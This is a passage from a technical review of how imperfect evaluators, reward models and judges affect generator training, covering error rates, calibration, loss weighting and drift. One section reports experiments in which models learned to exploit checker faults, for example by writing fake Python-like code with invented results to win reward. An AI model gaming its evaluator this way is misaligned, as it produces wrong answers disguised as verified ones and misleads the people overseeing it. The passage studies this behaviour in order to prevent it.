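Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this process for random errors. The direction of learning depends on J = a − f. If J is positive, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with perfect rewards, but takes longer, roughly twice as long at J = 0.5. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same change of direction at J = 0. With limited training, however, slower learning means a lower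 final score.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how the pattern of random errors affects training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 small programming problems, each with three unit tests, which check a program's output for a given input. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote 16 programs. The researchers then reversed some of the test results in four patterns, drawing new errors each time, and evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems with error-free test results. The scores below are for an error rate of 10%. They are close to the average share of tests passed, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

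| What each error reverses | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| Every test result for the whole group of programs | 0.883 |
| One test's result for the whole group | 0.881 |
| Every test result for one program | 0.863 |
| One test result for one program | 0.852 |

Errors shared by the whole group did the least harm, though some of the averages behind this finding come from only two training runs. Reversing every result in a group reverses the comparison between its programs, but on average 1 − 2p of the original signal remains, where p is the error rate. Errors in the results for single programs scramble the comparison within the group.

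When errors reversed all the results in a group, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the error-free score at error rates up to 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. The best scores fell by 8.3 points at 40% and by 30.1 points at 50%.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but a smaller share of the results accepted by the smaller judge were real passes. This share, the judge's precision, is the same quantity as P and also depends on how good the generator is, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the judges'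 own error rates.

Recurring errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums with decimal numbers, using an exact checker with specific faults added. When the checker rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and reached nearly the same final accuracy. When it accepted answers that were only close to the right number, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted every answer containing "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that accuracy in the "python" case was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an exact checker. Accuracy was 64.3% when the accepted word was "Certainly", which is easy to add to a correct solution. The initial false acceptance rate did not predict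 these outcomes, because answers that exploit a fault can be rare at first and become common once training rewards them.

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review of 58 studies uses the distinction between random and recurring evaluator errors to explain why some studies found noise nearly harmless and others found it destructive. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used wrong references that matched the model's own mistakes. Random errors mostly slow learning. Recurring false acceptances can make learning stall or collapse if the model finds a way to trigger them. Recurring errors that the model cannot exploit tend to have limited effects or to reduce accuracy gradually. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

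The studies disagree about which type of error is worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues found that at J = 0.3 the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Plesner and colleagues advised prioritizing precision in an earlier version of their study, but in the revised version they explain that their design could not separate the two types of error, because swapping the error rates left the distribution of training signals essentially unchanged. Gupta and Joshi also report that *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were right, and that correcting such false rejections raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

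### How far these results apply to weighted likelihood

The rule about the sign of J also holds for a single round of training on accepted answers: the accepted set is more accurate than the generator (P > g) exactly when a > f. But the size of the improvement depends on the ratio a/f, not on the difference a − f. In Gupta and Joshi's review, a language model checking mathematics answers accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, while a reward model accepted 60.8% and 2.0%. Their values of J are similar, 0.50 and 0.59, but for a generator that is right 10% of the time, the accepted answers would be 22% correct with the first evaluator and 77% with the second. The comparison is only illustrative because the rates come from different sets of answers, but it shows why false acceptances matter so much in augmentation.

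False rejections are probably less harmful in augmentation than in reinforcement learning, where they can directly lower the probability of a right answer.

The collapse that Egashira and colleagues observed required the evaluator to keep scoring new outputs as the model changed. A recurring error can grow much less when the model trains once on a fixed set of accepted answers. Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are right, and 1% are wrong and mention Python. If the evaluator accepts all of those wrong Python answers, 90% of the right answers and 20% of the other wrong ones, the wrong Python answers make up 1.6% of the accepted set. Dynamic augmentation could compound this increase from one epoch to the next.

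With quality weights, the generator cannot change which outputs the evaluator scores, so the evaluator's errors stay as common as they were in the original dataset. With difficulty weights, the evaluator scores new outputs, but the trigger never becomes part of the training target. If the generator happened to start writing "python", the weight would fall to nearly zero and training on the reference answer would almost stop. The generator would probably stop learning rather than collapse into writing invented code.

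There is less direct evidence from likelihood training of language models. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on different sets of 5,000 of its own programs. Training on programs that had passed newly written tests lowered the share of problems solved on the first attempt, but by less than training on randomly chosen programs or on failed ones. It also clearly increased the share solved at least once in five or ten attempts.

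## What calibration means for a weight and for a threshold

False acceptance and false rejection rates depend only on which side of a threshold each score falls. Loss weighting also depends on how far apart the scores are. An evaluator that ranks outputs well but assigns inaccurate scores can therefore be good enough for augmentation and still produce misleading weights.

### Why a threshold tolerates distorted scores

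If we apply a strictly increasing function g to every score s, the threshold g(θ) accepts the same answers that θ did, because s ≥ θ exactly when g(s) ≥ g(θ). For example, squaring turns scores of 0.9 and 0.6 into 0.81 and 0.36, and it turns a threshold of 0.7 into 0.49, which still accepts only the first answer.

Squaring the scores does change the weights. The ratio of the two quality weights goes from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1, and the ratio of the two difficulty weights goes from 1:4 to about 1:3.4. The function g preserves the ratios between quality weights only if it multiplies every score s by the same constant, and it preserves the ratios between difficulty weights only if it multiplies every 1 − s by the same constant. Restoring the original ratios requires knowing g.

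Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out that changing the scores while preserving their order also leaves AUROC unchanged. In the 2023 study, Gabburo and colleagues chose their evaluator's checkpoint by AUROC, which favoured good ranking. Their loss weights also needed the scores themselves to be accurate.

Someone still has to find the right threshold. Keeping a fixed share of the answers, such as the top fifth, requires no calibration. Another option is to label a sample of the accepted answers and adjust the threshold, which takes only a few labels. But a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.9, depends on the evaluator's calibration just as a weight does.

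### An overconfident evaluator

If one group of answers is correct 90% of the time and another group of the same size is correct 50% of the time, a calibrated evaluator might score them 0.90 and 0.50. An overconfident one might score them 0.99 and 0.80.

| Use of the scores | Calibrated (0.90, 0.50) | Overconfident (0.99, 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality weights, w = s | 1.8:1 | 1.24:1 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.1 | 55:1 | 6.7:1 |
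| Difficulty weights, w = 1 − s | 1:5 | 1:20 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | Passes the better group | Passes both groups |

Quality weights apply to existing targets, and overconfident scores bring training closer to unweighted training. Correct targets make up 70% of the data and get 76% of the total weight with calibrated scores, but 72% with overconfident ones. Overconfidence has a larger effect with a fixed threshold, where the correct share of the accepted set falls from 90% to 70%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 restores the 90%, but weighting has no threshold to adjust.

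Difficulty weights are based on scores of the generator's own answers. If the score s is calibrated, a weight of 1 − s gives each group training in proportion to its errors. The better group contains 10 of every 60 errors, or 17%, and gets 17% of the weight. With the overconfident scores it gets under 5%, so training puts very little weight on questions that the generator still gets wrong one time in ten. Difficulty weights are especially sensitive to scoring errors near the top of the scale, where moving a score from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the weight.

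Scores that are too low have the opposite effect on difficulty weights. If the evaluator gave the two groups scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio of their weights would be only 1:1.75, and a threshold of 0.7 would reject everything. This may have happened to some extent on WQA in the 2023 study.

### The bias of a weighted loss

Let c be 1 if a target is correct and 0 if it is not, and let ℓ be the generator's loss on it. Ideally, a quality weight would count only correct targets, giving an average loss of E[cℓ]. Using the evaluator's score s instead of c biases this average by E[(s − c)ℓ].

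To see where this bias comes from, consider only the targets that share a score s. The average of sℓ among them is s · E[ℓ|s]. By the definition of covariance, the average of cℓ is E[c|s] · E[ℓ|s] + Cov(c, ℓ|s). Subtracting and then averaging over all scores gives

E[(s − c)ℓ] = E[(s − E[c|s]) · E[ℓ|s]] − E[Cov(c, ℓ|s)]

Calibration means that E[c|s] = s, which removes the calibration term, E[(s − E[c|s]) · E[ℓ|s]]. Even then, the covariance term remains if correct and incorrect targets with the same score tend to have different losses.

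A length bias can cause this. Suppose half the targets are short and 90% correct, with a loss of 2 each, and half are long and 50% correct, with a loss of 10 each because the loss adds up over more tokens. An evaluator that overrates long targets gives every target, short or long, a score of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the targets are correct. But the weighted loss averages 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, while the loss on correct targets alone averages (0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 10)/2 = 3.4. The bias of 0.8 comes entirely from the covariance term. Long targets supply 83% of the weighted loss, compared with 74% of the loss on correct targets.

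Averaging the loss over tokens would shrink this gap but not remove the problem, because training follows the gradient and the same formula holds with ∇ℓ in place of ℓ. Two targets with equal losses can still have different gradients.

The formula also applies to difficulty weights, with both signs reversed. For these weights, c and s describe the generator's own answer, while ℓ is the loss on the existing target. The generator probably tends to answer wrongly when it gives the target a low probability, which makes ℓ high. If so, even a calibrated difficulty weight puts too little emphasis on the questions the generator gets wrong.

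*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) analyses the equivalent bias in reinforcement learning, where the score multiplies the gradient of an output's log probability, and concludes that a calibrated score causes no systematic bias in the expected gradient. That conclusion is wrong because the analysis leaves out the covariance term. Suppose 60% of a generator's outputs are correct and the evaluator gives every output a score of 0.6. The evaluator is calibrated, but the expected gradient is zero because the probabilities of all outputs cannot rise together. True labels would instead push the generator towards the correct outputs.

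If an evaluator only accepts or rejects, the bias of the gradient can be bounded without calibration. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the evaluator is wrong on a fraction ε of the sampled outputs and no single gradient is longer than G, the bias is at most Gε. The bias approaches this limit only if the errors push the gradient in a common direction. The proof concerns reinforcement learning, but the same argument works for likelihood training on accepted answers.

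### Calibration within groups

If the evaluator in the length example were calibrated separately on short and long targets, it would score them 0.9 and 0.5, and the bias would vanish. In general, calibration within groups removes the covariance that comes from differences between groups, but not the covariance within each group. That remainder is guaranteed to disappear only when the score equals the true probability of correctness for every input-output pair, which is far more than ordinary calibration requires.

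Multicalibration means calibration on many overlapping groups at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to language models that compare two answers, and treats their known biases as miscalibration within a group. For instance, it treats a preference for long answers as overconfidence on pairs in which one answer is longer. The paper divides the judge's confidence into bands and measures bias as the largest gap in any band between that confidence and how often people prefer the answer.

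The paper also proves that a judge can be calibrated overall and still have a very large bias. In one case covered by the proof, a judge gives every pair a score of 0.5, which is correct on average, but people always prefer the first answer in half of the pairs and never in the other half. The judge's score is therefore off by 0.5 within each half, the largest possible error for such a judge.

The paper's method corrects a judge by fitting a new score from the old one and a numerical representation of the text. The correction can protect a group that nobody has named, provided the representation captures either the judge's errors or membership of the group. Naming the group removes that condition, so a developer who suspects a length bias should give the recalibration method the length as well as the score. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026)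 adds groups based on a model's written reasoning, because simple features such as its length or its words of uncertainty can indicate whether the output is reliable.

Miscalibration within groups also affects a threshold. If short and long answers all score 0.7 but half of the long ones are wrong, any threshold must accept both groups or reject both. Moving the threshold can correct for a distortion of the whole scale, but it cannot fix the evaluator's ranking errors.

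### How well calibrated evaluators are

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups outputs into bins by score, then averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct outputs, weighted by bin size. An ECE of zero means the two match in every bin.

Shum and colleagues measured it for evaluators that judge whether a coding agent has fixed a software problem. An evaluator trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. The mix of successes and failures in the training data also mattered. For one agent, evaluators trained with two successes per failure and with one success per eight failures compared as follows:

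| Successes to failures in training | AUROC | ECE | Problems solved by the best-scored of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The calibration error more than quadrupled, but the evaluator's choice of the best attempt barely got worse. An evaluator trained mostly on failures probably learns that success is rare and scores every attempt too low, which does little harm to their ranking.

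The consequences in training can be much larger. Shum and colleagues compared two evaluators that improved the choice among 32 attempts by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other. The successful evaluator had about a third of the other's calibration error, but its AUROC was also 0.095 higher, and its training data came from more sources. In a later run, a model trained with a poorly calibrated evaluator scored 21.0 on a multilingual set of coding problems, compared with 33.0 with the final evaluator, but the poorly calibrated evaluator had also trained on a twentieth as much data. These comparisons show that an evaluator's ability to pick the best attempt is a poor predictor of how well it works in training, but they don't isolate the effect of calibration.

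Step-level reward models tend to be too optimistic. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had the generator finish each partial solution many times, then compared the share that ended correctly with the evaluator's score. Across six generators, the ECE of a leading evaluator ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH-500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems. Part of the cause is that the chance of finishing correctly depends on the generator, which the evaluator's score doesn't take into account, so the same score can't be right for both a weak generator and a strong one.

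Park and colleagues also tested a decision that depends on the score's value. They used the score to set how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64, and always ranked the solutions with the original evaluator. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved 64.4% of MATH-500 when it used all 64 samples. The original scores were so optimistic that the model sampled only about one solution per problem and solved 46.7%. With recalibrated scores, it sampled about 23 on average and solved 62.2%.

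General-purpose judges can be even worse. Afrin and Shihab prompted eight small language models to output the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks from arithmetic to summarisation. The mean squared gap between that probability and the outcome averaged 0.414, whereas always answering 0.5 would have given 0.25.

### A judge calibrated before training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a calibrated judge as the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model from their own company, FuturixAI, reads a problem and a solution and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. They ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results. They then fit two numbers, a and b, on labelled answers and compute

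r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

where p is the average probability, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability. This is Platt scaling. They report that about 100 labels are enough, though the judge they used for training had 1,024, all on mathematics answers from four other models.

Training with the judge's rewards on 5,584 mathematics problems raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a generator with 1.7 billion parameters from 72.2% to 76.8%. This is practically the same as with the true answers as the reward (76.9%), while random rewards gave 72.8%. During training, the judge's expected calibration error on the generator's answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge that used the ordinary token probabilities of the same underlying model. The generator trained with the second judge reached 75.5%, and the difference of 1.3 points is within the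 uncertainty of a single run.

Both judges were calibrated by the same procedure, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration contributed. This form of reinforcement learning also subtracts the average score of the answers to each problem. An error that raises all of those scores equally therefore cancels out, but it would not cancel out in a quality weight.

The calibration failed on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy of the generator on the 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge's scores averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 74.1% with the judge's reward, compared with 75.3% with a reward based on the true answers. Each result comes from a single run, so the gap could be due to chance. The judge's reward in this run also included partial credit for correct steps.

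Bayes' rule probably explains the overconfidence. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct, which is odds of 0.56. On the hard problems, the odds were only 0.20. If right answers get the same spread of scores on hard problems as on others, and wrong answers do too, then the odds that an answer with a given score is correct fall by the same factor. A score of 0.5, accurate on the calibration answers, would mean a probability of only 27% on the hard ones. This would also explain why the judge was slightly too cautious on the full set of problems, where the generator was right much more often than 36% of the time.

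The judge still ranked the hard answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. But at a threshold of 0.5 it passed 65% of the right answers and about 9.5% of the wrong ones, so the accepted answers would have been about 58% correct. Raising the threshold could help, but only if someone noticed the problem. The same problem can occur at stricter thresholds. Of the programming answers the judge scored above 0.9 before calibration, only 74% were correct, compared with 87% of the mathematics answers. Recalibrating with 100 labels from the programming task lowered the ECE on that task from 0.142 to 0.090.

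### Recalibrating on labelled answers

Recalibration needs few labels, but it holds only for answers like the labelled ones. Afrin and Shihab tested 1,176 transfers of judges' scores from one task to another. Platt scaling fitted on the original task had a harm rate of 0.34, while a one-parameter version fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled answers alone. With augmentation and difficulty weights, the answers change as the generator improves, so a developer may have to repeat the labelling during training.

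A curve that depends only on the score also can't separate groups with equal scores. In the length example, it would again map every target to 0.7. Park and colleagues found that such curves typically failed on the harder competition problems, so they retrained the evaluator's output layer, which can use the content of the problem and the solution. This lowered the ECE for one generator on those problems from 0.51 to 0.07. The method requires a separate set of sampled solutions and a separate fit for each generator.

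*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrects a length bias in reward models without labels. The method uses local regression to estimate the average score at each length, then subtracts that average. Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Language models trained on preferences from the corrected scores had win rates about 7 to 9.5 percentage points higher on a test that adjusts for length.

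The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. If longer answers are in fact better, it removes some of the reward they earned for quality. It would also change nothing in the length example, where short and long targets have the same average score even though one group is correct far more often. Its output is a corrected reward with no fixed scale, so it must be converted before it can serve as a probability.

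### Ranks, limits and measured precision

Replacing each score with its rank makes weights unaffected by any order-preserving distortion, and some methods for designing molecules weight examples this way. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by the share of a reference model's answers to the same prompt that it beats. The paper calls this calibration, but the share doesn't measure the probability that an answer is correct. It is estimated from 100 sampled answers per prompt, and by the paper's error bound, all the estimates for a prompt are within about 0.14 of the true values 95% of the time. With these ranks as rewards, reinforcement learning gave a better trade-off between winning comparisons and staying close to the original model on two dialogue tasks, and about the same trade-off on summarisation.

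Ranks don't preserve the absolute level of quality, because they spread evenly from 0 to 1 for every prompt, whether all the answers are good or all are bad. If 17% of the answers to a question are right and the evaluator ranks them perfectly, weights equal to the ranks still give the wrong answers 69% of the total weight. In the example with the two groups, ranking across both would give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This 3:1 ratio is the same for the calibrated and the overconfident evaluator, but it is higher than the true ratio of 1.8:1.

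Clipping, or limiting how extreme a weight can be, is simpler. Capping the overconfident scores at 0.95 would change the difficulty weights from 1:20 to 1:4, close to the true 1:5. It would also prevent an answer scored 1 from stopping training on its question. But it would make all scores above the cap equal, including accurate ones. Afrin and Shihab capped weights at the 95th percentile in a different setting, where they weighted answers from one task to resemble those from another. Clipping reduces the effect of a few extreme values, but it cannot correct errors in the middle of the scale.

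One can also ignore the score's value and measure how often the evaluator is right. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) did this in *CrossWeigh* for a model that tags the names of people, places and organisations in text. They divided the training sentences into ten parts and checked each part with a tagger trained on the other nine, excluding any sentence that shared a name with the part being checked. They flagged a sentence if the tagger disagreed with its human labels, and repeated the process three times with new divisions.

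They then examined 100 flagged sentences by hand and found that 27 had wrong labels. Since roughly 70% of the flagged sentences were fine, they multiplied a sentence's weight by 0.7 for every flag, so a sentence with three flags had a weight of 0.34. Unflagged sentences kept a weight of 1. The average F1 score over five runs rose from 92.87 to 93.19, a small gain but several times the variation between runs.

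| Factor per flag | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 92.87 |
| 0.9 | 93.01 |
| 0.7 | 93.19 |
| 0.5 | 93.21 |
| 0.3 | 92.79 |

A sample of 100 leaves the true error rate anywhere between about 19% and 36%, but the factor only had to be roughly right. When the weights treated the flags as much more reliable than they were, the tagger did worse than with no weighting, because most of the down-weighted sentences had correct labels. The method also gives every sentence with the same number of flags the same weight, however obvious its error. Multiplying the factors assumes the three checks are independent, but their taggers were trained on largely the same sentences, so 0.34 is probably too low for a sentence with three flags.

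## What happens when the generator moves beyond the evaluator's training data

Researchers usually test an evaluator on outputs similar to its training data. But a generator trained on its own high-scoring outputs gradually moves away from that data and produces more of whatever the evaluator overrates.

Suppose one output in 1,000 belongs to an odd type that is always wrong but scores 1, while every other output scores 0.5. The evaluator's error affects only 0.1% of a test set. But if the generator is repeatedly trained on its own outputs, weighted by score, the odds of generating this type double every round. After ten rounds, about half of all outputs are of this type. Filtering with a threshold of 0.9 is faster, because it accepts only the odd type in the first round.

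Quality weights on a fixed dataset would raise the odd type's share only once, from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the targets never change. Drift is therefore a risk when the generator is trained repeatedly on its own samples, whether they are weighted or filtered.

Researchers who design proteins and molecules met this problem early. They want something better than any example in their data, so they train an evaluator on laboratory measurements and have a generator search for outputs with higher predicted values. This search leads to outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which an evaluator trained on half of the range kept predicting higher values where the true function fell to zero.

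### Conditioning by adaptive sampling

The method in their paper, called CbAS, limits how far the generator can profit from such errors. It needs an evaluator that predicts a range of values for a sequence x, not just a single number, so that one can compute the probability that the true value y exceeds a threshold γ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a generative model p₀ on the sequences that the evaluator learned from, and start the generator q as a copy of it.
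2. Sample a batch of sequences from q and score them with the evaluator.
3. Set γ to a chosen percentile of the batch's scores, but never lower than in the previous round.
4. Give each sequence the weight w = P(y ≥ γ | x) × p₀(x) / q(x).
5. Retrain q on the batch with these weights, and return to step 2.

The first factor is a quality weight. The second corrects for the generator's movement by dividing a sequence's weight by 100 if q generates it 100 times as often as p₀ does. On average, the weighted loss then equals the loss from sampling p₀ and using only the first factor. For a given threshold γ, the ideal solution is therefore proportional to p₀(x) P(y ≥ γ | x), the same as for quality-weighted training on a fixed dataset drawn from p₀. Brookes and colleagues sample from the moving generator for efficiency, because almost no sequence from p₀ would pass a high threshold and nearly all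 the weights would be close to zero.

They compared CbAS with several rivals, including three that also train on the generator's samples but have no correction for its movement:

| Method | Weight of a sampled sequence |
|---|---|
| CbAS | P(y ≥ γ given x) × p₀(x) / q(x) |
| Design by adaptive sampling (DbAS) | P(y ≥ γ given x) |
| Reward-weighted regression | Proportional to exp(50 × predicted value) |
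| Threshold feedback | 1 if the predicted value exceeds a fixed threshold, otherwise 0 |

In threshold feedback, the accepted sequences replace the oldest ones in the training set, which slows the generator's movement.

The task was to design a protein that glows as brightly as possible. Since nobody had measured the new sequences, Brookes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to real measurements and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained the evaluators and p₀ on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data. Each method sampled 10,000 sequences per run, with three runs for each of three evaluators.

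CbAS reached the highest true brightness. With DbAS and reward-weighted regression, the evaluator predicted high values for sequences whose true values were low. Brookes and colleagues describe both methods as "led astray". Threshold feedback also ended below CbAS, though they do not describe it this way. All three evaluators were severely biased on sequences brighter than those they had trained on, even though two of them averaged 5 or 20 neural networks, a common way to estimate uncertainty.

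### Retraining the evaluator as the generator moves

CbAS restrains the generator and leaves the evaluator unchanged. In *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) instead retrain the evaluator every time the generator changes, a method they call autofocusing. They reuse the same labelled examples but weight each one by its probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the original data distribution. Retraining therefore emphasizes the examples that most resemble what the generator now produces.

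Reweighting the existing data needs no new measurements, but the effective sample size shrinks as the generator moves away from that data. To limit this, Fannjiang and Listgarten raised the weights to the power 0.2 in their main experiment, which reduces a hundredfold difference between weights to a factor of about 2.5.

In that experiment, the methods designed superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature, with the aim of raising that temperature. A model fitted to 21,263 known materials supplied the true critical temperatures, and the evaluator was trained on simulated materials resembling the 80% of known materials with the lowest critical temperatures. The table gives the median true temperature of the fifth of each method's designs that the evaluator scored highest, and the evaluator's typical error on those designs. All figures are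 in kelvins and are averages over ten trials.

| Method | True temperature, fixed evaluator | True temperature, autofocused | Evaluator's error, fixed | Evaluator's error, autofocused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| DbAS | 57.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Threshold feedback | 49.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 11.1 |

With a fixed evaluator, DbAS had a higher median than CbAS despite much larger prediction errors, although the best CbAS design was better (103.8 against 98.4). The correction that helped so much with proteins therefore made a less clear difference here. Reward-weighted regression had the most accurate evaluator and the lowest median, probably because its generator stayed close to the training data. Autofocusing raised reward-weighted regression's median by 28 kelvins even though the evaluator's error grew.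 A small evaluator error on the generator's outputs may therefore mean only that those outputs resemble the training data.

Fannjiang and Listgarten also show that if the evaluator's estimated probability of success differs from the true one by ε on average over the generator's outputs, then the true success rate is within ε of the predicted rate. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to estimate ε, which limits the bound's practical use.

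Autofocusing does not always help. *Bootstrapped Training of Score-Conditioned Generator for Offline Design of Biological Sequences* (Kim, Berto and colleagues, 2023) reports the score of the best of 128 designs on six tasks. CbAS averaged 0.717 without autofocusing and 0.672 with it, and most of the drop came from two RNA tasks. The best RNA sequences in the training data scored only about 0.12, while the designs scored around 0.5 or 0.6. Reweighting probably could not help much there because the data contained no examples like the designs.

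### Rank weights and weighted retraining

New measurements avoid this limit. Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, alternate between measuring new designs and retraining the generator on all the data, with weights that depend only on rank:

w ∝ 1 / (kN + rank)

N is the number of examples, and an example's rank is the number of examples with better values, so the best has rank 0. The constant k controls how steeply the weights fall with rank. As k grows, the weights approach equality, and at k = 0 the best example gets all the weight. For N = 10,000 and k = 0.001, the best example has twice the weight of the example at rank 10 and 100 times the weight of the example at rank 990.

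These weights let a few new examples strongly influence the generator if they rank highly. If 50 new designs take the top 50 places among 10,000 examples, they receive about 26% of the total weight, compared with 0.5% under equal weights. New designs that rank poorly receive little weight and barely change the generator.

Tripp and colleagues tested the method on simple shapes, arithmetic expressions and molecules. Weighting and retraining each helped on its own, and combining them worked best on all three tasks. On the molecule task, a standard test that rewards a computed chemical property, the combination reached 27.84 after 500 evaluations. The best earlier machine-learning result they found was 11.84 after about 5,000 evaluations. A specialised chemistry method was ahead at 100 evaluations, with a score of 18.39.

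DbAS, reward-weighted regression and threshold feedback did worse than Tripp and colleagues' method on all three tasks, even with 5,000 evaluations. Tripp and colleagues attribute this partly to 0/1 weights and partly to how the methods find new designs. Their method searches with a model that predicts which designs are promising, whereas the others only sample from the generator. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rank weights. The weights also came from the true objective instead of a learned evaluator, so the generator could not exploit an evaluator's errors through them.

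Kim and colleagues used the same rank weights without any new measurements. Their generator produces a sequence for a requested score. In each round, it produces sequences for the highest possible score, a fixed evaluator scores them, and the best are added to the training data with the evaluator's scores as labels. The figures below are average true scores over 128 designs.

| Training | RNA-A | RNA-B | RNA-C | DNA binding | DNA expression | Fluorescent protein |
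|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.388 | 0.350 | 0.394 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.457 |
| Rank weights | 0.483 | 0.468 | 0.441 | 0.662 | 0.586 | 0.281 |
| Rank weights and added data | 0.408 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.666 | 0.689 | 0.470 |

Rank weights alone helped on every task except the protein task. Adding evaluator-labelled data then lowered all three RNA scores, raised the DNA-expression and protein scores considerably, and barely changed the DNA-binding score. When the evaluator also selected the final 128 designs from a larger pool, the added data improved all six scores, with gains of 0.02 to 0.03 on the RNA tasks. Apparently, the evaluator could still remove many of the bad designs that training on its labels had produced.

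### Many rounds of verified data

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of repeated filtering in linear regression. A model generates examples, a verifier accepts those that agree closely enough with its own, possibly biased, estimate of the parameters, and the next model trains only on the accepted examples.

After one round of training on filtered data, the expected error has three sources. The first is random noise in the generated examples, which adds less error as the number of accepted examples grows. The second is the limited size of the original dataset. Filtering reduces this error by rejecting outputs far from the verifier's estimate. The third is the verifier's bias. One round helps when filtering removes more random error than the bias adds. In simulations with 100 real and 800 generated examples, one round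 helped when the bias was small and hurt when it was large.

Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. If that estimate has a squared error of 1, a model that starts with a squared error of 4 improves to 1, and a model that starts at 0.25 worsens to 1. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where it ends. Even an unbiased verifier needs several rounds, because the accepted examples still contain some of the previous model's error. Augmentation that keeps the original targets should pull the generator less strongly toward the verifier's estimate, since those targets hold the generator near the original data.

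Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the 10% of generated images that looked most real for each digit. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The distance fell quickly at first, then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. With verifiers trained on less data, progress stopped earlier or reversed. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly.

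*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) studies a different filter, a classifier meant to keep real examples and discard generated ones, regardless of whether they are correct. Let α be the share of fresh real data in a round, e₁ the fraction of real examples the classifier wrongly discards, and e₂ the fraction of generated examples it wrongly keeps. The earlier purity formula, with real examples in place of right answers, gives the real share after filtering, α′. With α = 0.2, e₁ = 0.1 and e₂ = 0.3, filtering raises the real share from 20% to 43% but keeps only 42% of the data. A classifier that decides by coin toss halves the data without changing the mix.

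Bakshi and Chakraborty analyze a simple model that estimates how often each token occurs. They show that each round multiplies the previous squared error by about (1 − α′)² and adds an error inversely proportional to the number of examples kept. In one example, filtering lowers the multiplier from 0.64 to 0.33, so it helps if enough data remain. The benefit shrinks as the generator improves, because generated examples become harder to distinguish from real ones, even with the best classifier.

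If α is zero, so is α′, however good the classifier is. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove more generally that a new round of training offers no statistical advantage over the original data if it brings no new information about the true distribution. The digit experiment is consistent with this result. The generator improved without any new real images of its own because the verifier had learned from 60,000 images, and its choices passed some of that information to a generator that had seen only 500. Repeated augmentation can therefore improve a generator only as far as the information from its evaluator, or some other source of fresh data, allows.

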